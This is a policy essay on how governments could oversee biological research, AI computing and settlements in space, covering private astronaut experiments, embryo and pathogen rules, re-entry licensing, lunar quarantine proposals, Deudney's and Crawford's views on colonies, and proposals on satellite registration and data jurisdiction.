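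Even Rahimzadeh and colleagues considered making research a condition of flying in the early years, because so few people fly that each could teach doctors a great deal. They concluded that compulsion could violate passengers' autonomy, but left open whether a company might turn away someone who declined. In an earlier version of the article, *Human Research in Commercial Spaceflight*, Rahimzadeh, Caulfield and colleagues also said it was unclear whether members of one crew could fall under different national laws.

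One experiment seems to confirm the worry. Nearly 70 percent of NASA's astronauts develop some degree of a syndrome that affects their vision, and doctors suspect that pressure inside the skull causes it. A probe in the brain would measure the pressure best but is too dangerous for spaceflight. Researchers instead proposed implanting a catheter in the lower spine and connecting it to a sensor under the skin. NASA judged even this too risky for long missions. The Translational Research Institute for Space Health then pursued the idea with a commercial spaceflight company, planning to test it on a healthy private passenger.

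However, NASA funds the institute, so moving the study to a private flight did not take it outside the federal ethics rules. The risk had also changed, which is a reasonable ground for deciding differently. Donoviel told O'Callaghan that infection was a danger during a six-month stay on the International Space Station, while a private flight might last only days.

Donoviel also called the private Inspiration4 flight of 2021 a "watershed moment", because its four passengers took their own blood samples without having to meet any ethical standards. But *Transcriptomics analysis reveals molecular alterations underpinning spaceflight dermatology*, a skin study that used the crew's samples, reports that the ethics board at Weill Cornell Medicine approved the work and that the crew gave informed consent. Universities and journals generally insist on such approval, so scientists who want to publish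 will usually get it even if the law doesn't require it. A company that keeps its results secret has less reason to seek approval. Paul Wolpe, formerly NASA's senior bioethicist, told O'Callaghan that no law prevents a company from going without it, though he thought a smart company would follow the federal rules voluntarily in case a passenger sued.

### Funding, markets and territory

Donoviel's remark fairly describes the Common Rule, the federal policy on research with human subjects. Wolpe says the rule requires animal tests first, an analysis of risks and benefits, and a right to refuse without penalty. But other biomedical rules apply no matter who funds the research.

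| Rule | What makes it apply | Effect on a privately funded experiment in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Common Rule | US federal funding or involvement | Usually none |
| FDA rules on trials and approval | A product the FDA regulates, or data submitted to it | Strong if the company wants American sales |
| US rules on dangerous pathogens | Mainly possession in the United States | Strong before launch and after landing, unclear in between |
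| National embryo laws | Mainly the place where the work happens | Often unclear |
| Biological Weapons Convention | A state's territory, jurisdiction or control | Applies, but only to weapons |

The FDA has its own requirements for consent and ethics review in trials of any drug, biological product or medical device it regulates. A surgeon in Houston who implanted an experimental pressure sensor in a private astronaut would have to follow them even if the operation were privately funded. A company that ran its whole trial on a foreign-registered station would still have trouble using the results. The FDA accepts foreign trials in support of an application only if they followed good clinical practice, which includes review by an independent ethics committee.

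The American market has the same influence over stem-cell research. In *Stem Cells in Space*, Bass describes researchers at the University of California, San Diego, who tested a cancer drug candidate on the International Space Station during private missions. Some changes in cancer and immune cells seem to happen faster in orbit, so researchers can see a drug's effects sooner. But the FDA regulates stem-cell therapies as biological products, and their developers must show that they are safe, pure and potent. Bass notes that cells grown in weightlessness may behave differently from those grown on Earth, and that the FDA may need new protocols to judge them. A company that made stem cells in orbit could therefore face more questions from the FDA than one that made them in the United States.

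A company that did not want American approval could bring its patients to the treatment, as Minicircle does in Próspera. But a seat to orbit costs tens of millions of dollars, far more than a flight to Honduras.

Rules on pathogens vary in the same way. The National Institutes of Health's biosafety guidelines for genetically modified organisms bind institutions that take its money for such research. By contrast, anyone in the United States who holds a germ on the federal list of "select agents", such as the Ebola virus or the anthrax bacterium, must register, pass security checks and accept inspections. It is unclear whether these duties continue aboard a spacecraft, since American courts presume that statutes apply only within US jurisdiction. Launching a germ is not an export, for the same reason that launching a chip is not. The FAA's payload review fills part of the gap because it can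 consider public health, but it depends on the company saying what it is sending.

American criminal law covers serious crimes such as assault and manslaughter aboard spacecraft on the US register, from when the doors close on Earth until they open again after landing. Prosecutors could therefore treat an experiment on an unwilling passenger as an assault, but they would have a much weaker case if the passenger had agreed to a foolish experiment.

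The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 applies regardless of money or markets. Its members, which include nearly every country, may not develop or keep germs or toxins of types or in amounts that have no peaceful justification. Each member must also prevent anyone from doing so on its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control, including on a space station on its register. A lenient state therefore has a more specific duty under the Convention than under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty.

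But the convention permits peaceful work on dangerous germs and sets no safety standards for it. A company that made a flu virus more contagious in order to develop a vaccine could argue that it was complying. The convention also has no inspectors, so other members would struggle to check that claim even if the laboratory were on the ground.

### SpaceBorn's embryos

SpaceBorn United, a Dutch company, plans to conceive human embryos in orbit. Its founder, Egbert Edelbroek, told O'Callaghan that the long-term goal is a full nine-month pregnancy and birth in space. Factories in Space's *SpaceBorn United* describes a small incubator that would bring sperm and eggs together in orbit and let the embryos develop under artificial gravity. After five days it would freeze them and return them to Earth, where any pregnancy would take place. The company plans to start with mouse cells, then use embryo-like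 structures made from human stem cells, and only then use human eggs and sperm.

It has made little progress. In June 2025 the space magazine ROOM (2025) reported the incubator's first test in orbit, which carried no human material, and said mouse embryos would follow in early 2026. They had not flown by April 2026, when Cursor's *Student team builds satellite for fertilization in space* described a new prototype.

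So far SpaceBorn has sought approval rather than tried to avoid oversight. The ethics committee at Ghent University in Belgium approved its experiments on the ground, according to ROOM (2025). The company has also set up its own ethics panel, though a panel appointed by the company is less independent. Launch companies can also block an experiment that no law forbids. Edelbroek told Cursor that the main concern before the first flight was whether SpaceX would allow the incubator on its rocket, given the strict regulations and technical requirements.

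A researcher could also escape Dutch embryo law without going to orbit. The Netherlands bans creating human embryos solely for research, while Belgium allows it under certain conditions. The US government refuses to fund research that creates or destroys embryos, but no federal law bans such research when it is privately funded. SpaceBorn wants to go to space to study reproduction there.

The person most at risk would be a future child, who could not consent. Donoviel warned that an embryo might look normal in space and show abnormalities only later. National Geographic's *Can Humans Get Pregnant in Space?* describes experiments in which longer exposure to microgravity slowed embryo growth and reduced embryo quality. Under SpaceBorn's near-term plan, however, a doctor on Earth would have to place the embryo in a woman's womb. Health authorities could forbid fertility clinics to do this, even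 without power over the incubator.

The Chinese government has gone further than the startup. In May 2026 it sent embryo-like structures made from human stem cells to its Tiangong space station, in what the Chinese Academy of Sciences calls the first study of its kind, according to Scientific American's *China just launched fake human embryos to its space station*.

### The tardigrades aboard Beresheet

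A reviewer can judge only what a company discloses. In April 2019 Beresheet, a lunar lander built for the Israeli nonprofit SpaceIL, crashed on the Moon. It carried an archive of human knowledge from the American Arch Mission Foundation. That August the foundation's cofounder, Nova Spivack, revealed that the archive also contained human DNA and thousands of dehydrated tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive long periods of drying and extreme cold. He had not told SpaceIL. The lander had launched from Florida after an FAA payload review, and nobody who approved the mission appears to have known about the animals.

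The tardigrades were harmless. They cannot revive without water, and the crash probably killed them. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid harmful contamination of the Moon and other celestial bodies, but a few dead or dormant animals on a lifeless surface hardly count as that. The international guidelines of the time did not forbid taking organisms to the Moon. They mainly called for missions to document what they carried, which SpaceIL could not do because it did not know the tardigrades were aboard. No government is known to have punished the foundation.

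The concealment is more worrying than the cargo, because payload reviewers rely on documents and do not normally cut open sealed components to look for life. The foundation had no harmful purpose, but the secret might never have come out if the foundation had not revealed it. Its cargo was also not meant to return, whereas a company that wants something back from space has to deal with officials again.

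### Varda's wait to land

In June 2023 Varda Space Industries, a California company, launched a small uncrewed capsule to grow crystals of ritonavir, an HIV drug, in orbit. It hoped to bring them down that summer at a military range in Utah. The Air Force did not clear the landing, and in September the FAA refused a re-entry license because Varda had not shown that it met the requirements. The FAA issued the license on February 14, 2024, and the capsule landed a week later, eight months after launch.

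The dispute was about bringing the capsule down safely, not about the drug, but it shows how strong this control can be. Varda had finished its experiment and could not retrieve the product until two government agencies agreed. The FAA had contributed to the problem by letting the capsule launch before Varda had permission to bring it back. Since April 2024, the agency has required operators to hold a re-entry license before it approves the launch of such a capsule.

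Varda's second capsule landed at the Koonibba range in South Australia on February 28, 2025, and its third landed there in May. Varda needed approval from two governments for these landings, although they look like regulatory arbitrage. American law requires an American company to have an FAA license for a re-entry anywhere in the world, and Australia requires its own authorization.

A foreign company that launched outside the United States would not need the FAA's approval. It could look for a country with looser landing rules or bring its capsule down in the open ocean. After an ocean landing, a ship would have to carry the capsule into port, where customs and health officials could open it.

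Return capsules may become much more common. ISS National Lab reports that a subsidiary of the space company Redwire has booked the first dedicated flight of SpaceX's Starfall capsule, in 2028. It will carry up to 32 miniature laboratories that grow crystals. More than 50 of these laboratories have flown to the International Space Station since 2023. SpaceX will mostly choose the experiments on Starfall, while the FAA concentrates on the flight. Re-entry licensing gives officials a chance to ask about biology, but the FAA is not a biosafety agency.

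### Moxley and Ricciardi's laboratory on the Moon

People who want to use space for containment start with material already in space. In a May 2026 paper in the journal *Ambio*, Frederick Moxley, who runs a technical consultancy in Idaho, and Anthony Ricciardi, an invasive-species biologist at McGill University, propose a quarantine laboratory on the Moon. According to McGill University's *NASA should build a biocontainment facility on the moon to protect Earth* (2026), all material from the Moon, Mars and beyond would go there first, and only robots would handle it.

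The main argument comes from Ricciardi's field, where biologists have found that species introduced to the wrong place can spread uncontrollably and do permanent damage, and that it is often hard to predict which ones will. Moxley and Ricciardi think that an organism from another world could do the same, and that no laboratory on Earth can be guaranteed to contain it. The Moon is three days away and has no apparent life to infect. Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs* reports that the lunar laboratory would have a new safety rating above biosafety level 4, the highest on Earth, and that nothing could leave until the robots had confirmed it was sterile.

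404 Media's *We Need to Quarantine Aliens on the Moon, Scientists Propose* (2026) quotes Moxley and Ricciardi as calling the cost "negligible" beside the devastation an invasive alien organism might cause. The cost of almost any precaution would look small by that comparison. A government would need to know how much safer the Moon is than a very good laboratory on Earth, and what the extra safety would cost. Moxley and Ricciardi also describe the odds of a disaster as "largely unknowable", so they cannot say how much risk a lunar laboratory would remove.

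### NASA's Antaeus study

NASA had sponsored a much more detailed plan decades earlier. In the summer of 1978, 16 professors spent ten weeks at its Ames Research Center designing a space station to quarantine samples from Mars. They named it Antaeus, after a giant in Greek myth who drew his strength from the Earth and lost it when Hercules lifted him off the ground.

NASA's *Orbiting Quarantine Facility* (1981) describes three barriers. Sealed cabinets would hold the sample, a system of procedures and equipment would separate the laboratory from the rest of the station, and space itself would protect the Earth. *Safeguarding Earth from Martians* (2017) gives the working plan. A robotic spacecraft would bring one kilogram of Martian material to Earth orbit, and a crew of five would spend 60 days testing 100 grams of it:

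| Test | Grams |
|---|---|
| Growing microbes from the sample | 12 |
| Exposing living cells from more than 100 Earth species to it | 12 |
| Looking for metabolism | 6 |
| Searching under microscopes for cells and fossils | 6 |
| Chemical analysis | 10 |
| Follow-up tests | 54 |

If the crew found no life, the other 900 grams would go to Earth, at a total cost of $1.66 billion. If it did find life, work could continue in orbit for up to six and a half years, and the cost might reach $2.2 billion. Both figures relied on NASA's very optimistic prices for the space shuttle. If there was a leak, the crew could detach the laboratory, but a shuttle would have to deliver a rocket kit to push it up to an orbit 8,000 km high.

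NASA never built the station. Perspectives Daily (2021) observes that the station's designers seemed to equate safety with separation, yet planned to put Martian soil in contact with cells from Earth. They had a good reason, since this was the most direct test of whether the soil was dangerous, but it would have created in orbit the contact that the quarantine was supposed to prevent.

### Crews, crashes and changing microbes

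Antaeus would have put five people next to the sample. If one had become infected, NASA would have had to choose between bringing a possible alien disease to Earth and leaving an astronaut in orbit. McGill University lists astronaut exposure among the scenarios that worry Moxley and Ricciardi. Their robots would reduce the danger, but they want the laboratory to be part of NASA's planned Moon base, where people would live before returning to Earth.

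Shuttle traffic to Antaeus would have been a problem even with a healthy crew. Every month, a shuttle would have delivered a new supply module and returned the old one, which also stored waste, to Earth. The longest mission would have used about 80 modules. At an altitude of 296 km, the station would also have needed regular thruster firings to stay in orbit. If the crew had abandoned it after an accident, it would eventually have fallen into the atmosphere with the sample aboard, unless someone had first moved the laboratory to a higher orbit.

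Moxley and Ricciardi would avoid dangerous returns by releasing only sterile material. The Antaeus designers had considered sterilizing samples on the way from Mars, but noted that this would probably damage what scientists wanted to study. If all material must be sterile before it comes to Earth, a spacecraft might sterilize it on the way home without a lunar laboratory. A laboratory on the Moon is most useful for studying living samples that never leave, though Carpineti notes in *As We Collect Samples Of Other Worlds* that confirming a discovery of life might still require the better instruments on Earth.

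Microbes can also change in space. Strains of *Enterobacter bugandensis*, a bacterium that can cause septic shock in infants, have mutated aboard the International Space Station and resist several drugs. Gizmodo reports that researchers suspected weightlessness had helped the bacteria pick up foreign genes. In *Scientists call for a secure lunar quarantine facility for extraterrestrial samples*, Ricciardi describes a possible "rebound contamination", in which people carry a microbe to Mars, it evolves there, and a later mission brings it back as something new. This is a sensible reason to check what returns from space, and also a reason not to send dangerous germs up. *Salmonella* that flew on a space shuttle in 2006 was deadlier to mice than the same strain grown on the ground.

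Specialists who plan sample returns mostly prefer to do the work on Earth. Whetsel, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Siqueira-Batista and Gómez*, write that "assured containment" of unsterilized material has long been central to American and European plans for samples from Mars. The expert Spry told Scientific American that an isolation facility on Earth with level 4 safety was a reasonable approach. But the historian Dagomar Degroot found that the quarantine for the Apollo astronauts was mostly for show, with leaking suits and sterilizing equipment that cracked or melted, according to Fast Company Middle East. Those failures happened on the ground, where technicians could reach the equipment, whereas a facility on the Moon might be three days from the nearest spare part. NASA does not need to decide soon, because its mission to fetch the Martian samples has been canceled.

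Containment is not a good reason to move work on Earth's own germs to orbit, although a company could cite it to ask for lighter rules. Martian soil starts outside Earth's biosphere, so a quarantine in space can intercept it before it reaches Earth. A flu virus from a laboratory in Maryland would have to be launched on a rocket that might explode, and the scientists studying it could carry it back when they returned. They would need sealed cabinets in either place, but on the ground they would have hospitals and inspectors nearby.

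### What comes down as data

The re-entry license gives governments a control over biology that they lack over orbital computing, but it works only on physical things.

| What the company brings back | How it reaches Earth | Where a government can step in |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model or its answers | Data link | Ground stations and sales |
| Drug crystals or cells | Capsule | Re-entry license, customs and drug approval |
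| Frozen embryos | Capsule | Re-entry license and fertility clinics |
| Test subjects | Crewed capsule | Re-entry license, courts and medical regulators |
| Measurements or a genome | Data link | Ground stations and rules on using the information |

Astronauts have sequenced DNA in orbit since 2016. A private laboratory could study a dangerous organism there, transmit its genome to Earth and burn up the samples in the atmosphere. The FAA's power to refuse a landing would not stop the genome, which would arrive as a file as easy to copy as an AI model. Governments would have to act where somebody tried to turn that file into an organism, for example by requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen orders.

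A company that sold medicines would find it harder to rely only on data from orbit. It could use that data to choose a promising drug and then manufacture it on the ground, but the FDA would still need evidence from patients before approving it. Experiments on people leave the most evidence of what was done, because the subjects come home and can see a doctor, talk to a journalist or hire a lawyer.

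## Whether settlements on the Moon or Mars would be harder to govern

Settlers on the Moon or Mars might stay for life, whereas passengers on a private space station come home after days or months. A settlement could eventually have its own industry, police and elections. The longest stay on the Moon so far lasted about three days, in 1972, and no one has been to Mars. But the first settlers would already have law to follow, because the Outer Space Treaty covers people and equipment on other worlds as well as in orbit.

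### Residents under Article VIII

The State of registry keeps jurisdiction over a space object and its personnel on the surface of the Moon or Mars, just as it does in orbit. If an American company landed a US-registered habitat on the Moon, US law would apply to everyone who worked in it, wherever they came from. Japanese law would apply in a Japanese-registered habitat next door, and the ground between the two would belong to no state.

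This arrangement would fit less well as the settlement grew. Article VIII gives jurisdiction over objects "launched into outer space", but a greenhouse built from lunar soil would not have been launched. The article does mention objects constructed on a celestial body, but only to protect their ownership. A government could argue that the greenhouse was part of the registered base, or rely on Article VI and the nationality of the builders. "Personnel" also doesn't clearly describe a retired settler or a child born on Mars, though the child would probably inherit a nationality from its parents.

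A firm could make little use of these gaps in a settlement's early years, when almost everything and everyone there would have come from Earth.

### The right to visit

Article XII opens bases on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other states that are party to the treaty. *Artículo XII*, a legal commentary by Smith, quotes the rule as covering "all stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles" there. Visitors must give reasonable notice so that the two sides can consult and take safety precautions. No such right exists for stations in orbit. A firm that wanted to keep foreign officials out of its laboratory would therefore have a stronger legal position in orbit than on the Moon.

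The right to visit under Article XII has limits. States must open their stations "on a basis of reciprocity", and a host might argue that a country with no base of its own has nothing to offer in return. Visitors must also give notice, so the host has time to hide things, and an operator can delete an AI model in minutes. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is stronger, since its inspectors may enter any station at any time. Article XII does not expressly allow visitors to copy files, take samples or stop the work. Visitors would also need transport, perhaps from the company they wanted to inspect.

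### Starlink's "free planet"

In 2020 SpaceX asked people testing its Starlink internet service to accept a clause in which both parties "recognize Mars as a free planet" where no Earth-based government has authority or sovereignty over activities (Salmeri, 2020). They would resolve disputes about service on Mars, or on the way there, through "self-governing principles" established when people settled the planet. According to Inverse's *Read the fine print*, the terms applied California law to service around the Earth or the Moon. A later version, which the blogger disktnk copied in June 2025, applies Texas law instead but keeps the Mars clause almost unchanged.

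No government has sovereignty over Mars, as the clause says, but the clause is wrong to deny governments authority there, since Articles VI and VIII apply on Mars as they do in orbit. A contract between SpaceX and its customers cannot change the United States' obligations to other countries or limit what Congress may forbid an American company to do.

Kancelaria Skarbiec's *One Small Click for Man*, a law firm's commentary, overstates the void in space law when it suggests that companies are filling it with their terms of service. At most, the clause might matter in a dispute over a settler's internet bill, and a court would first have to determine what the self-governing principles were. The clause is better evidence of SpaceX's ambitions, which would matter if the company ran both the ships and the communications.

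### Deudney's case for staying home

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, considers self-governing settlements a danger to everyone. His book *Dark Skies* (2020) argues that people should not colonize space for at least several centuries. He supports satellites and space science, but writes that for now "our best strategy is to stay home" and deal with nuclear, climate and biological dangers (quoted in Perkovich 2022).

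One of the six threats Deudney lists is "restraint reversal", the weakening of treaties and other limits on dangerous technologies. His reasoning depends on war. In a 2016 interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, he described a "solar archipelago" of inhabited worlds with no common government. Their people would become different from one another, perhaps even biologically, and the machines they needed to live and travel there could do more damage than nuclear weapons. Earth would have to unite and arm itself against them.

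According to The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, a critical article by Al Globus, Deudney expects this military pressure to loosen limits on nuclear weapons and make similar limits on biotechnology or AI harder to agree on. A government that fears a rival is less willing to give up a weapon the rival might build.

This argument is about what governments on Earth would do, and it could be correct even if no firm ever moved its work into space. It is less clear whether Deudney also thinks settlements would shelter forbidden research. Fenwick (2022), in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, reports that he thinks this about AI, because Earth could not stop distant colonies from building an unfriendly system. Roy (2020), in a review also titled *Dark Skies*, attributes a similar argument to Deudney, that one isolated settlement could pursue genetic engineering that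 Earth and the other settlements had renounced.

Neither reviewer quotes a passage to support the claim, and Deudney did not make it in the interview. He clearly made the broader point about restraint, and he probably made this narrower one too. But the narrower point is about colonies that Earth no longer controls, not companies that move their work to avoid regulators and sell the results back home.

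Deudney expects life inside a space colony to be "micro-totalitarian", because everyone's survival would depend on whoever ran the machinery. Bayesian Investor's *Dark Skies* (2023) quotes Deudney's remark that ships are never democracies, and replies that eighteenth-century pirate ships were. But pirates could go ashore, and Bowen, a specialist in space warfare, attributes the danger of despotism to the lack of any alternative outside the habitat. If an employer on Mars owned the air supply, its workers would find it very hard to report a violation or refuse to take part in a medical trial.

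### What the critics say

Deudney worries that settlers could use asteroids as weapons by steering them into the Earth, but Globus points out that aiming an asteroid is much harder than making it miss, and that a suitable one might not come along for centuries. Nuclear weapons are easier to hide and to use. If asteroids are poor weapons, settlements put less military pressure on Earth's treaties. Globus also doubts that anyone can predict what will happen to treaties so far ahead.

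Bayesian Investor counts about 11 years of war in four centuries between Britain and the colonies it settled. Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, sees no compelling reason to expect space either to solve familiar political problems or to make them radically worse. Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* argues that Deudney's proposed ban on settlement could be hard to enforce, because other states might not be willing to do what it took to stop a great power that broke it.

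Roy and Globus think that space settlement could make dangerous research safer. Scientists could work in a remote facility surrounded by vacuum, and someone could destroy the facility if anything escaped. This argument resembles the case for quarantining alien samples on the Moon. Yet Globus concedes that space settlements would make it much easier to create a dangerous new species, because the work could be "tucked away in one or a few settlements".

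That concession seriously weakens the argument. Distance helps contain an accident, but it also hides a deliberate project. To destroy the facility, someone would have to know about it, be able to reach it and be willing to kill the people inside. A vacuum also would not stop a laboratory from transmitting an AI model or a virus genome to Earth.

### Crawford's federation

Ian Crawford, a planetary scientist at Birkbeck College in London, agrees with Deudney that an ungoverned expansion would be dangerous. In *Brightening the Skies* (2022), he proposes putting colonies under a common government rather than forbidding them. He would begin by strengthening the United Nations' existing space bodies. Later steps might include creating a world space agency or giving a new role to the Trusteeship Council, a UN organ that no longer has any work. Eventually, a federal world government would include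 each colony from its founding. It would handle only matters that its members could not manage alone, and it would guarantee colonists' rights against their local rulers.

His model is the United States, which grew from 13 states to 50 under one constitution. He argues that distance would not prevent such a union in space. A message takes at most 20 minutes to reach Mars and about five hours to reach Pluto, while a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787.

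But enforcement also depends on how fast people can travel. In 1787 an official could follow the letter to Georgia within weeks. With current rockets, a trip to Mars takes six months or more, and good launch windows open about every 26 months. A federal judge could hear a witness on Mars and issue an order the same day, but would have to rely on officials already there to carry it out.

The American union did fight a civil war, after the southern states seceded over slavery. Crawford does not count the war as a failure of the federal constitution, and thinks the union prevented many other wars. But the secession is especially relevant to regulatory havens because the southern states were protecting a practice that others wanted to restrict, and a colony whose economy depended on forbidden research would have a similar motive to secede. Deudney also considered a federation of worlds, but dismissed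 the idea by comparing it to failed attempts to federate the British Empire. Crawford finds the comparison forced, although he admits that humanity is still a long way from such a federation.

### From outpost to independent state

Earth's control over a settlement would depend largely on what the settlement still needed from Earth. The stages below are a forecast, and a real settlement might stop at any of them or fail.

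| Stage (forecast) | What it needs from Earth | How Earth could still apply pressure | Work that could harm Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied outpost | Nearly everything, including crews | Launches, supplies, registration, visits and action against the parent company | AI models and other files; germs on returning ships |
| Partly self-sufficient town | Chips, medicines and complex machinery | Export controls, markets, visits and action against the parent company | The same, from larger laboratories that are harder to monitor |
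| Independent state | Whatever it chooses to trade for | Trade, diplomacy, quarantine and force | All of these, and perhaps heavy spacecraft or asteroids used as weapons |

An outpost that depends on supplies from Earth would probably be easier to control than an orbital data center. Satellites can work for years without resupply, but a crew needs food and spare parts. A government could withhold supplies, but it would find it hard to cut off food, because that would kill people and Article V of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to help astronauts in distress. It could instead send food while holding back chips, laboratory equipment and new researchers, or stop all supplies and offer the crew a trip home.

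An outpost would also be a poor place to train a powerful AI model, since shipping the chips there would cost more than shipping them to orbit. Biological work would threaten Earth mainly through returning people and cargo. The journey from the Moon takes about three days, so an infected traveler might still feel well on landing. On the much longer trip from Mars, most acute infections would cause symptoms before the ship arrived.

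A partly self-sufficient town might produce its own water, oxygen, power and building materials. Roy expects settlements to keep importing plants, animals and microbes to renew their living systems. Advanced chips would probably be among the last things a town learned to make, because chip factories need many specialized suppliers, so an embargo could still limit its AI work, but slowly. Because ships could leave for Mars only every 26 months or so, a prudent town there would stock more than two years of essentials.

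Local officials would matter much more by then, because they would run the police and some of their neighbors might depend on the disputed work for a living. Honduras has not managed to close Próspera, which is on one of its own islands, and a government millions of kilometers away would have a harder time. That government could still act against a parent company on Earth and stop it from selling the results there. This would discourage most businesses, but not residents who wanted the research for themselves.

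**If settlers declared an independent state**, governments on Earth would have to decide whether to recognize it, because the Outer Space Treaty has no procedure for this. Unless the new state joined the treaty, it could refuse the visits that Article XII provides for. It could also allow research that other countries banned, as any foreign country can now. To stop that research, those countries would have to bargain with it, stop trading with it or threaten it. If it also made its own chips, export controls would not prevent it from training a dangerous AI model and sending the model to Earth.

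Estimates of when this might happen are little better than guesses. *Space Sustainability* (2026) calls colonizing planets largely "techno-utopian" and unfeasible in any useful time frame. A review of Deudney's book in The New Atlantis says that English colonists in America took some 150 years to rebel, and suggests doubling or tripling that for Mars, to 300 to 450 years after the first colony, unless some amazing new technology appears. AI might be such a technology, if it could run mines and factories with few people. Fenwick notes that Deudney does not consider how AI would affect settlement.

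Even if the date is distant, governments still have to decide when to make the rules. The ethicist Marko Kovic warns that they may not agree on how to govern space colonies "before it is too late". *The nutshell kings* (2022), a defense of space settlement, replies, "Too late for what exactly?" One answer is that it could become too late to require inspections, because governments can make them a condition of supplying an outpost but would need an independent state's consent.

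## Proposals for closing the gaps

Governments have the most influence over space companies while those companies still need rockets, chips and customers from Earth, so most people who want new rules want them soon. In March 2026, National Law Review estimated that 18 to 24 months remained before market pressure and rivalry between countries would make agreement much harder. It gave no basis for the figure, and van Berkel estimates that nobody will be able to train a leading model cost-effectively in orbit by then. But companies may already be building constellations to run models, and they will resist new rules more once they have spent billions on satellites.

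### A genuine link for satellites

Ali, who warned of "orbital regulatory arbitrage", would require a genuine link between a satellite and the state that registers it, according to Legal Theory Blog. Von der Dunk made a similar proposal in 2012. Such a rule could stop a company from registering its satellites in a lenient state merely by opening a subsidiary there.

The rule would have to define the link, which the law of the sea never did. If incorporation were enough, the rule would change little. A stricter test could require the people who control the satellite to work in the country that registers it. Dalby Overseas, the subsidiary that a San Francisco AI company set up in a country with no AI law, would fail that test if engineers in San Francisco ran its satellites. The United States could then register the satellites instead, because they launched from Florida.

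An amendment to the Registration Convention would bind only the states that accepted it, and a lenient state would have little reason to accept. But the United States, as a launching State, could already withhold its agreement to a registration when the company had no real connection to the proposed registry. Even a strict test of that connection would not affect a company like Tolman, which really is based in the lenient country.

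Ali also proposes conflict rules for data processed in orbit, which courts would use to decide which country's law governs a dispute involving several countries. These rules would presumably give more weight to the law of the users' own country than to that of the country where the satellite is registered. A German customer's data would then stay under German law wherever the satellite was registered. The GDPR already has much the same effect in German courts, but courts in a country of registration with lenient laws might not apply it unless that country adopted the same conflict rules. The rules would also do little about a company that trained a dangerous model on data not tied to particular people.

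A third proposal is a compensation fund that covers more than physical damage. It could pay victims such as the Madrid hospital attacked with a model trained in orbit, but only after the harm, and somebody would have to finance it. The fund also would not help governments find out what a satellite was computing.

### The "digital flag state"

Joseph Yaffe is the chief operating and legal officer of Aetherflux, an American company that plans to put data centers in orbit. In Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026), he proposes extending the registering state's jurisdiction explicitly from the satellite to the data aboard. His rule has three parts:

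- For privacy and export law, regulators would treat a satellite licensed in the United States as American soil.
- Other countries' data laws would apply only at the ground stations where data leaves or returns to Earth, which he compares to customs gates.
- Passing over a country would not bring the data under that country's law.

Yaffe gives the example of a New York bank that sends its fraud-detection model to a satellite. Twenty minutes later the satellite passes over a country under American sanctions, and the bank's risk officers aren't sure whether they have exported the model there. The third part of the rule would reassure them, although it mostly confirms existing law.

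The second part of Yaffe's proposal could make space a better haven. If a company sent German customers' data to a satellite registered in a country with no privacy law, the GDPR would apply when the data left Frankfurt and when it came back, but not in between. The company could process the data in orbit in ways the GDPR forbids and return only the result. Yaffe would deliberately let the satellite's registry decide which law governs the data, a principle that Ali considers a danger.

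Yaffe would require operators to prove cryptographically that nobody had tampered with their hardware. This would protect the bank from intruders, but it would not stop an operator from misusing data with its own government's permission. The United States could adopt the rule for its own laws, but the European Union would have to give up some of its authority. It is unlikely to do that while any country can run a lenient registry.

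National Law Review favors giving jurisdiction to the country where the operator is incorporated and mainly works. It compares this rule to maritime law, but maritime law gives jurisdiction to the country where a ship is registered. The difference is an advantage here because a company could not escape oversight by registering its satellites abroad. The rule would still need a tiebreaker for a company like Dalby Overseas, which is incorporated in one country and run from another.

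### A license for the mission itself

The United States could close part of the gap alone by requiring approval for what a spacecraft does in orbit. Disruptive Competition Project's *Space-based Data Centers*, an article from a technology policy site, asks Congress to:

- prevent flags of convenience in space
- hold space operators to the rules for similar work on Earth, where those rules can apply
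- let regulators make exceptions for rules that nobody could practically enforce in space
- give one regulator authority over new kinds of space activity, with room to adapt the rules

The last request responds partly to the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which made it harder for agencies to read old statutes as covering new activities. The FCC has this problem with orbital data centers. National Law Review's *Bringing Order to Orbit* (2026) observes that they raise questions about the scope of the agency's authority.

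The article does not explain how Congress would prevent flags of convenience. Congress could require American companies and the foreign firms they control to get approval wherever they register their satellites. The second request would help with biology, where it is unclear whether duties such as registering dangerous germs still apply in orbit. But the third request could undo much of this. Inspections are the most important rule but among the hardest to enforce in space, so an operator could ask to be exempt from them.

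The voluntary American certificate falls well short of this plan. Greenberg Traurig's *Office of Space Commerce Launches Mission Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes the pilot as non-binding. But the Office of Space Commerce lists orbital data centers among activities that may need more specific commitments, so it could ask about models and computing power. It could also look more closely at a company after credible signs of a violation and revoke the certificate.

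The certificate could also weaken an existing check. The FAA might accept it in place of its own review of a payload's effect on national security, treaty obligations and foreign policy, and review only public health and safety itself. A process in which approval is the default would then replace a mandatory review.

National Law Review suggests that operators register their AI systems' capabilities, training data and purposes with an international body before launch, much as aircraft makers get a design certified. No such body exists. Registration would also have to cover later changes, because an operator can replace the model after launch.

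### Europe's market-access rule

Article 23a of the draft EU Space Act is aimed at companies that operate outside the Union and sell the resulting data inside it. According to *From Satellites to Data*, an analysis by the law firm E+H, a foreign operator would register its activities with the Union and appoint a legal representative there under the compromise text. The Union would issue an electronic certificate for each activity, and the certificate could accompany the data so that buyers could check where it came from. European institutions and central government authorities would have to use certified data in the services they buy.

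The Commission could fine a violator up to twice its profits from the violation, or up to 2 percent of its worldwide revenue if nobody could determine the profits. For Dalby, the San Francisco parent with $2 billion in revenue, 2 percent would be $40 million, compared with New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation.

The draft defines space-based data broadly enough that it might include an AI model's answer sent from orbit. However, the rule applies only if supplying such data is the whole service or a decisive part of it, and E+H's examples are satellite communications, images and maps. The certificate would cover safety, resilience and environmental rules, not the model. Still, European officials could question a named representative and close their market to the provider, which would be useful if lawmakers later added conditions about AI.

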